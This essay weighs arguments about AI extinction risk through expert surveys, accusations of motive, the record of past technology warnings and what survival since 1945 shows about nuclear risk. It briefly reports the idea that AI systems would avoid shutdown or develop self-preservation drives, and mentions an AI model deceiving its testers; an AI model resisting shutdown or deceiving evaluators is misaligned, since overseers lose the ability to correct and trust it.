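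Another of the ideas is *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being shut down. Field writes in his abstract that 21 percent of experts "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had at most heard of the term. The experts were therefore less ignorant than the abstract suggests, though most still couldn't have explained the idea.

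Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion, about as little as in the surveys about science in general. Much of this correlation may come from about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme he belonged to. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave the statement that people overstate the risks an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

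Field suggests that experts may doubt the danger because they haven't read the research. But people could just as plausibly read the research because they are already worried. People who know what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but few would conclude that everybody else is sceptical because they haven't studied it. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds.

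Field tested this by asking each of 87 respondents to read one of four short texts, including a passage about the dangers of AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. That counts a little against Field's explanation, but the experiment was very small, and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

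The most worried experts also had gaps in their knowledge. They were slightly less familiar than the others with some standard machine learning ideas, such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another. So either side can call the other ignorant by choosing what to test. It also isn't clear that knowing the terms matters much, because 51 percent of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them barely knew the term for the theory that predicts this.

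### Two questions for AI researchers

Larger surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, introduced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, over half the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey from June and July 2024 that asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk.

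AI Impacts asked how likely a disaster is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worries people most. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 20 percent but worried most about criminals using AI, all of them would appear alarmed about extinction in the first survey and none would in the second. The 3.4 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is a serious possibility.

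AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction also depend on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked about extinction in several ways. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance. For one version the median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave high estimates that raised the average to 16 percent. About two-thirds of the researchers expected superhuman AI to do more good than harm, yet nearly half of those still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

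Critics object to asking for such a number at all. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the question treats researchers as if they could predict the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other concerns. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is also critical and mentions the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound her methods are.

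The critics have a point, because a question about extinction makes people consider something they might not have thought of themselves. But a question that allows only one answer leaves out everything except each person's main worry. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, even the most common worry, deliberate misuse by criminals and others, came up in only 10.6 percent of answers. More people gave the public misunderstanding AI as their main worry (5.4 percent) than gave extinction.

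The figure for extinction also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4.0 percent, and had other categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12 percent. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of the larger group who worried about control. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns.

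It remains odd that so many researchers give extinction a 10 percent chance but so few name it first. A 10 percent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Perhaps researchers worry most about immediate harms they see in their own work, just as someone living below a weak dam may worry more about next month's rent. Or perhaps they don't fully believe the numbers they give in surveys, which would be a reason to give those numbers less weight.

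Opinions may have shifted since 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could sign without believing that a slowdown was already needed. In a survey published that autumn, more than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

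### Researchers and the public

The deficit model predicts that the public should be more afraid of AI than the people who study it. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 British government survey of the public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 28 percent of the public did. This fits the prediction, though people who expect a technology to do good are also more likely to make a career of it.

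The public and researchers differed mostly about the benefits. Both groups picked the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36 percent of the public said they didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, and fewer than 1 percent of researchers agreed. So if researchers know something the public doesn't, it may be what AI is good for. Hundreds of millions more people have started using AI since 2023, and many of them have presumably learned this.

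Experts can also be more aware than the public of both benefits and dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent thought that both the risks and the benefits were high, compared with 21 percent of the public. The scientists were also much less likely than the public to see high risks and few benefits. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has argued that the people closest to a technology, knowing how much could go wrong, are often less certain about it than people one step removed.

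### Before and after a lecture

If learning about a technology calms people, a public lecture should leave them less afraid, unless the speaker is trying to frighten them. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. After the talk, the physicist Greg Kestin spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

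About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. They picked a range for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster if the companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the one around 70 percent. How much people changed their minds depended on how much they had already heard.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate |
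|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, so that figure is weak evidence.

The results show that information can make people more afraid, but most of this information came from an advocate. A good speaker for the other side might have lowered the estimates just as easily. Some people may also have felt they ought to sound more worried after an hour of warnings. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which may reflect persuasion more than understanding, since they had spent only one evening on a subject about which experts disagree.

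The answers from before the talk are more useful for testing the deficit model. People who had read a lot about the danger were, on average, neither more nor less worried than people who had read only a little. But this audience is a poor sample for testing whether ignorant people worry more than informed ones. They had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93 percent already agreed that preventing it should be a global priority. By comparison, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

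### Accusations of motive

People who reject warnings about AI often suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote in a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are, but outsiders have only his word for what people say in private.

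People who take the warnings seriously make a similar accusation, that the industry is paying for the backlash. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, to oppose candidates who favour strict regulation of AI. OpenAI's chief executive had signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so people making either accusation can cite the same company as an example.

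If researchers talked about extinction to promote their employers' products, those at companies should mention it more often than those at universities. Karanam writes that in a survey, about the same share of each group named it as their main worry. Researchers at companies were also more likely to complain about hype (7 percent, against 4 percent elsewhere). This is evidence that researchers in general aren't advertising, but it is weaker evidence about executives, who have more to gain and weren't the subject of the survey.

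Other results suggest people's jobs do influence what they worry about. Researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named environmental damage as their main concern, compared with 2 percent at universities. People who work on AI safety have a stake too, since fewer organisations would employ them if everyone agreed AI was safe. In all these cases the beliefs might have come before the jobs, because people tend to choose jobs that fit what they already believe.

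The people who run the surveys also have commitments. AI Impacts studies the risk of extinction, and it asks about extinction directly. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to pay more attention to the social harms of AI, and they present their 3 percent figure as a corrective to the focus on extinction. These commitments don't mean that anyone falsified a result. Both groups published their questions, so readers can check what each survey measured.

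A warning is more believable if the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left a job at a leading AI company, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, although he also gained a very large audience. The 1,200 employees who asked for help with a possible slowdown kept their jobs, but many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if progress stopped. They may be risking less than it seems, because a slowdown that applied to every company would hurt each company less than stopping alone.

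Motives matter most when a listener has to take someone's word. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is a personal judgment that nobody else can recalculate, so it is reasonable to ask what he knows and what he stands to gain. When researchers report that an AI model deceived the people testing it, others can repeat the test. If they get the same result, it no longer matters much who ran the test first or why.

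## What the record of past warnings shows

Nobody can test by experiment whether AI would cause human extinction, so people often ask how earlier warnings about other technologies turned out. Some were *false alarms*, warnings about harms that didn't exist. There were also *missed alarms*, real harms that people ignored or didn't foresee. It's hard to say which is more common, because most people who write about the record have picked their examples to make a point.

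### Coffee, printing and electricity

In December 1675, Charles II of England ordered the country's coffee houses to close. In his proclamation, quoted by the podcast Pessimists Archive, he blamed them for "very evil and dangerous effects", such as tradesmen wasting their time. After protests, he withdrew the order in less than two weeks. Mecca and Istanbul had already been hostile to coffee, and Sweden banned it five times, according to Popular Science's *4 times drinking coffee was illegal*.

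In the fifteenth century, a monk and scribe named Filippo de Strata wrote to the Doge of Venice to attack the printing press. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts his complaint that printers sold suggestive books so cheaply that even young girls could learn sin from Ovid. He also had a financial motive, since his monastery earned money from handwritten manuscripts. Electricity frightened people too. After workmen wired the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife reportedly left the light switches to the staff for fear of a shock.

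People once warned against coffee, printing and electric light, which billions now use. If people have raised the alarm over almost every important invention and have almost always been wrong, a new alarm is probably wrong too. This reasoning requires no understanding of AI, just as a householder whose smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast can sensibly guess that it is toast again without knowing how the detector works. LeCun also compared AI with an earlier invention in Time's interview *Yann LeCun*. Asked about the misuse of freely available AI models, he pointed out that the printing press had also helped people with bad intentions.

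The argument requires that false alarms greatly outnumber true ones, and a few stories about kings and monks can't establish that. It still allows for some past fears to have been reasonable, because someone who assumes that new technology is usually good can change their mind when there is strong evidence of danger.

### Picked examples and random ones

In 2024 Alexander tried to work out what the coffee story could prove. By itself it refutes only the belief that feared harms always arrive, which hardly anyone holds. He noticed that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts also said that perpetual motion was impossible, and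 they were right.

Perhaps people tell the coffee story to remind listeners of many similar false alarms. Alexander replies that listeners can just as easily remember tobacco or leaded petrol. To draw a conclusion, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than missed dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this, and that it may be impossible.

He also argues that an example's value depends on how someone found it. Suppose one person believes 90 percent of past alarms were false and another believes 10 percent were. An advocate who searches history for a false alarm will find one whoever is right, so the coffee story gives no reason to prefer either belief. But a historian who picks one past alarm at random is nine times as likely to get a false one if the first person is right than if the second is. Three false alarms in three random picks would multiply the odds in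 favor of the first person's belief by 729.

### Alarms that people missed

Examples of correct warnings are just as easy to find. Charles II's grandfather, James I, attacked tobacco in a pamphlet of 1604 and called smoking "dangerous to the Lungs". He had little evidence and also objected to the smell. Good evidence came in 1950, when researchers in Britain and America published large studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. The tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the link, and the average American adult went on smoking more each year until the early 1960s. Tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. Nobody could have predicted from the quality of their arguments that James would be right about tobacco and Charles wrong about coffee.

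The warnings about leaded petrol were much better founded. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after breathing the compound's fumes at a refinery in New Jersey. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the lead in exhaust would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by an average of 2.6 points per person, or 824 million points in total.

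The first official warning about asbestos came in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that its sharp dust was harming workers. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 and did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in the hundreds of thousands.

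Thalidomide is a less clear case because the early warning was about a different harm. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the American government, refused to approve it until the maker supplied better evidence of safety. She grew more worried when she read that it could damage nerves in adults. Doctors in Germany and Australia publicly linked it to birth defects only in late 1961, and it harmed about 10,000 babies in all. Kelsey kept it off the American market without predicting the main danger. The case is good evidence for requiring safety tests of drugs, but weaker evidence about how reliable warnings are.

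Midgley also developed the refrigerants called CFCs, in about 1928, and nobody gave an early warning about them. People welcomed them because older refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Manufacturers disputed this, but in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Slides from CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, cite a United Nations estimate that action since then avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

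As Jonas noted, a warning that people heed can look false afterwards, which makes the record hard to interpret. The millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, was one candidate for a study of false alarms, according to edie. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs by then, so the quiet New Year may have been the result of the warning. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that the danger was at least partly exaggerated.

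### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the largest attempt to count false alarms instead of relying on individual stories. It collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that governments or the public overreacted to a danger, and checked each claim against later science. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, reviews the results and counts only four of the 88 as false alarms.

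| How the reviewers classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
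| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The reviewers looked for cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most cases came from only four works. One, cited for 28 of the 88 cases, was an early edition of *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) by the American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from food and chemical companies. Another was by Wildavsky. These writers had good reason to choose convincing examples, yet their lists included ozone depletion, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

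Only four cases counted as false alarms, partly because the definition was strict. Regulators had to have acted, and scientists had to have later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk didn't exist. Scientists are rarely that confident that a risk is absent. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing it. Cases without enough evidence either way went into the unsettled group.

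Hansen and Tickner excluded some of the best-known false alarms because regulators had not acted on them. In 1998 a small study suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, might be connected with autism. Much larger studies found no link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner list the case as an unregulated alarm. But many British parents refused the vaccine, and by 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in Britain. Hansen and Tickner also excluded a scare about coffee because no government restricted coffee over it.

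If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated ones proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, more than half the list. The true number is lower, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious infections. But the table is still compatible with anything from 4 to more than 40 false alarms, so it doesn't settle much about how common they are.

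The group of real risks is also open to question. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the reviewers called some risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says, for example, that they treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. They also counted acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, though a government study found most forests unharmed. A warning could therefore count as correct even if it greatly exaggerated the damage.

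The agency that published the chapter favours precaution, and so do the people who did the sorting. Tickner had co-edited a book that grew out of the Wingspread conference. The agency's first volume on the subject, in 2001, consisted of 14 missed alarms. Its editors asked industry for examples of false alarms but considered none suitable. The preface to the 2013 volume says there is "something profoundly wrong" with the way people live today. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, cites that preface in an article on Cambridge Network as proof that the report is political. People who favour precaution might see an unsettled case as a danger that science hasn't yet confirmed, while Wildavsky would see a scare for which no one had found evidence.

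Hansen and Tickner published their full list, admitted that some of their judgments were subjective and invited others to repeat the work. The larger problem is that people have drawn conclusions the list can't support. PreventionWeb reported the count as support for the claim that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", but the reviewers didn't add up the benefits and costs of precaution. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed ones, although they had no comparable count of missed alarms. Their list contains only warnings that somebody had already called false, so it can't show what share of all warnings are false.

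Acting on one of their four false alarms may still have been a good decision. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists knew of no new strain that had failed to cause a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000. The epidemic never came, but the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost America $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar loss, then, ignoring its side effects, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent.

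### A smaller and fairer sample

The sociologist Allan Mazur chose cases in a better way. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book in Resources, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in 1977. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, at a time when scientists still disagreed about many of them. Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 weren't.

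Of these warnings, 58 percent proved correct, though with so few cases the true rate for warnings of this kind could easily be anywhere from 40 to 75 percent. Even 40 percent would contradict the claim that people are almost always wrong to fear a technology. But these were health warnings that had become national controversies, and Lawless didn't draw them at random from all complaints.

Mazur also found that warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were less reliable when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. Exceptions are easy to find. Rachel Carson, for example, was working as a journalist when she warned about the pesticide DDT. Warnings about AI come from both published experiments and campaigns, so by Mazur's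 test some deserve more trust than others. Most of them also reached the public in 2026 amid a lot of other alarming news about AI, which by the same test is a reason to be cautious about believing them.

### "The Doomers Were Right"

All these counts assume that people can agree afterwards on whether a warning came true. In *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, the blogger algon33 argues that many mocked predictions did come true. He notes that LeCun has compared the fear of AI to the fear of coffee. But kings feared that coffee houses would breed rebellion, and revolutionaries did meet in them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories, and few people can now recite an epic poem. Textile workers lost their jobs to machines, as they had feared.

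Transformer's history of the textile workers supports this last example. The Luddites, who smashed machines in England in the 1810s, were mostly skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships. Wages and living standards then stagnated for roughly three decades while productivity and profits grew. The Luddites were right about their own trade, although industry later made almost everyone richer. Transformer argues that opposition to AI will probably fail as theirs did. But a technology can spread despite opposition and still do the harm its opponents predicted.

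According to algon33, people today count such fears as refuted because they no longer mind the result. De Strata wouldn't have agreed that the printing press proved him wrong, since girls can now read Ovid freely. Divorce rates rose, as people who warned against easier divorce had predicted, but many of their descendants think the increase is justified because it lets people leave bad marriages. Our ancestors might also find our lives worse in other ways, algon33 points out, because we seldom sing together and children no longer roam alone.

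Some of the examples are weak. The essay offers no evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It also concedes that the critics got many details wrong and missed large benefits, and that most of these changes were worth having. The fact that some rebels drank coffee doesn't confirm a king's prediction that coffee houses would destroy society. Still, the essay weakens the argument from past panics, because some of the supposed errors reflect changes in taste. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to get used to it.

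### Safe doses

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier versions of the same warning came to nothing. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), Alexander answers them with a story about a patient who wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him against 250 milligrams, and later against 500, but he takes both doses and is fine each time. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

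The doctor said that 100 milligrams might kill the patient, not that it would, and that the danger would grow with the dose. The safe doses showed that he could tolerate those amounts, but they revealed little about 1,000 milligrams.

A run of safe steps can make the next one more dangerous. Suppose a patient raises his dose in ten steps and knows that one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, will kill him. His chance of dying at the first step is 1 in 10. After three safe steps, seven remain, so his chance of dying at the fourth is 1 in 7. If he survives nine, he is certain to die at the tenth.

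People have made the patient's argument about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024 some opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models said that safety researchers had already been wrong about smaller ones. Alexander replies that an AI that is harmless at one size may be harmful at ten times that size.

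Alexander's drug comparison depends on the danger rising with the dose. Every drug, like water, is poisonous in a large enough amount. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. That is a good reason to expect serious harm at some level of ability, but extinction would require much more. Someone like Marcus, who has never seen a convincing account of how AI would kill everyone, needn't accept that any level of ability would be fatal.

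### Warnings that can't fail

Someone could use the drug story to excuse any warning, however often it failed. Alexander therefore adds a character called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. They win several times and don't abolish democracy. Unlike the risk from a growing dose, this risk has no obvious reason to rise with each election, so people should gradually stop believing her.

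The more confident a warning was, the more a safe outcome counts against it. Suppose Penny puts the chance of a dictatorship at 90 percent per term, a sceptic puts it near zero, and a listener thinks either is equally likely to be right. One safe term cuts the odds in Penny's favour to a tenth of what they were, and three cut them to a thousandth. If she had said 2 percent, she would still have a 48.5 percent chance of being right after three safe terms, and it would take 114 safe terms to cut her odds to a tenth. Similarly, the harmless release of GPT-2 is strong evidence against anyone who was sure it would cause a disaster, but almost none against someone who saw a small risk.

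Someone who never gives a number, and who would issue the same warning whatever the tests showed, can't lose credibility by being proved wrong. But such a warning doesn't help anyone tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one. For a warning to be useful, the person giving it has to state what would count against it, for example that a model is safe to release if it fails certain tests of hacking ability.

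Too many false alarms can also lead to deaths, because people start to ignore true ones. In the United States between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

### Two reference classes

Even a complete and honest record of past technologies would not settle which of them resemble AI. Doctors face the same difficulty with tests for rare diseases. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a positive result is much stronger evidence of disease in a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever than in someone chosen at random. Suppose a test detects 99 percent of cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a randomly chosen person who tests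 positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. If 1 in 5 people with the rash and fever have the disease, one of them who tests positive has about a 96 percent chance of being ill.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. If a disaster has happened in k of n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose someone counts all technologies as cases and lists 10,000 of them, none of which has killed billions of people. The chance that the next one will is then 1 in 10,002, or about 0.01 percent. If only technologies able to kill billions count, there may be just two cases, nuclear weapons and engineered germs. Neither has killed billions, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 4.

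Whether to build a technology can depend on which others we compare it with to estimate its danger. The technology that would save 1 million lives but might kill everyone is worth building only if the probability of killing everyone is below 1 in 8,000. The estimate is below that threshold if we compare the technology with all others, but above it if we compare it only with those able to kill billions.

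Neither figure is very reliable. The rule assumes a 50 percent chance before counting any cases, and two cases don't move it far, so the 1 in 4 comes mostly from that assumption. The 10,000 technologies include hair clips and ploughs, which couldn't have killed billions of people. Adding more such items lowers the estimate without providing any evidence about AI.

Grouping AI with nuclear weapons assumes part of what Pinker and Marcus dispute, and grouping it with ordinary inventions assumes part of what Hinton and Hubinger dispute. Some people defend the broader group because nobody has built a superhuman AI yet, so nobody knows where it belongs. It is more useful to ask what an AI system could do and who could stop it, as engineers do when they judge a new reactor by its design.

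The record of nuclear and biological weapons also gives little support to judging a technology only by its benefits. Governments have restricted nuclear weapons and banned biological ones by treaty, so any safety these technologies have shown has been under controls, and some of it may have been luck.

Mazur's cases have a similar limit. They involved threats to health, such as thalidomide and DDT. They show how often people were right about harms that society could survive, but provide very little evidence about warnings of harms that it could not.

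## What survival so far proves, tested on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best test of the survival argument because they have existed longer than any other technology that could kill billions of people. The argument is that a dangerous technology would have destroyed us by now, so a technology that hasn't destroyed us is safe. The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons, but few people would agree that thousands of warheads are safe because nobody has set one off in a war since 1945.

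The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is wrong. A danger can be serious without being almost certain to strike within 81 years, the time from the bombing of Hiroshima to 2026. For example, someone may drive home drunk every Saturday for years without crashing.

James Lewis comes close to making this argument about AI in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the 1960s predictions of an age of famine. Yet he makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers the only real existential threat any technology has posed. Nuclear war hasn't happened either, so he can't be separating it from the other fears by whether the disaster came. He takes it seriously because of what the weapons can do. Missiles could reach their targets in under 40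 minutes, and a large war would have killed hundreds of millions of people. He can still dismiss AI by arguing that it has no comparable power, but then the list of past panics adds little to his case.

Some people use the survival argument to defend existing nuclear policy. In 2008, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has studied the risk of nuclear war for decades, described their argument that the world had gone 63 years without a world war, "a record run", so nobody should interfere with a successful policy. Hellman asked how anyone could reject a change as too risky without knowing how risky the existing policy was.

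### Accepting the conclusion

One reply to the comparison is to agree that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous than people think. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), the political scientist John Mueller points out that people have feared surprise attacks, accidental wars and nuclear terrorism for decades, and none of them has happened. He concludes that unless we are "the luckiest people in history", people have overstated the risks.

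Mueller also offers evidence other than survival. He argues that Soviet leaders did not want a third world war after what their country suffered in the first two, and he cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that every Warsaw Pact war plan assumed NATO would attack first. He also notes that few countries have wanted the bomb, and that terrorists would have to complete a long series of risky steps to build one. This is better evidence than the years of peace because it concerns the causes of war. But it applies mostly to wars that somebody chooses to start, and much of the fear has been about accidents and misunderstandings.

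*Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, a May 2026 essay in Quillette, accepts that nuclear war is possible for as long as the weapons exist, but argues that they are a net good because fear of them has prevented another world war. It suggests that without them, such a war might kill more than 90 million people.

Whether that makes the weapons worth having depends on the yearly chance of a nuclear war. Suppose they have prevented one war of that size in 81 years, and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people. They then save lives on balance only if the chance of a nuclear war over the whole period was below 9 percent, or about 0.12 percent a year. If they prevented three such wars, the limit rises to about 0.4 percent a year. The essay doesn't estimate this chance, so it doesn't establish that the weapons were worth having.

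Mueller thinks the great powers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons, while the Quillette essay gives the weapons much of the credit. Both explanations predict what happened, so we can't tell from the peace alone which is right.

### What 81 years can show

If the annual hazard of nuclear war has been constant, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is easy to calculate.

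| Annual hazard | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The 81 years of survival since 1945 nearly rule out a 10 percent annual risk of nuclear war. Someone who thought in 1945 that annual risks of 0.1 percent and 10 percent were equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 4,700 to 1. But if they had thought 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely, they should now favour the lower one by only about 2 to 1. A 1 percent annual risk is still serious, since it makes nuclear war more likely than not within the next 81 years.

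Survival so far is still some reason to lower an estimate of the risk. Someone in 1945 who gave equal weight to all four hazards in the table would have estimated an average risk of 3.5 percent a year. By 2026, survival should have lowered that estimate to about 0.5 percent a year, with a 27 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years.

Different starting assumptions would give a different figure. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, puts the chance of nuclear war next year at 1 in 83, or 1.2 percent, and gives only an even chance of another 81 years without one. Because there are no wars to count, the rule's starting assumption of a 50 percent chance still affects the estimate a lot after eight decades.

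These figures also show what is wrong with Mueller's choice between astonishing luck and exaggerated risk. If the hazard had been 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving the 73 years before he wrote would have been 1 in 2,200. If it had been 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 48 percent, and survival would not have required astonishing luck.

Hellman made a similar point in a 2009 essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought it striking that 64 years had passed without a war among nuclear states. Hellman replied that people can project that record no more than 21 years ahead with 95 percent confidence, or 14 years with 99 percent confidence.

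His figures match a standard calculation. If the chance of nuclear war were about 4.6 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for those 64 years would have been 5 percent, and the average wait for a war would be about 21 years. By 2026, the same method gives an average wait of 27 years, the shortest that the record can't rule out at 95 percent confidence. The record therefore gives little assurance of safety, but it is no reason to expect a war by 2053.

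### Snow's ten years

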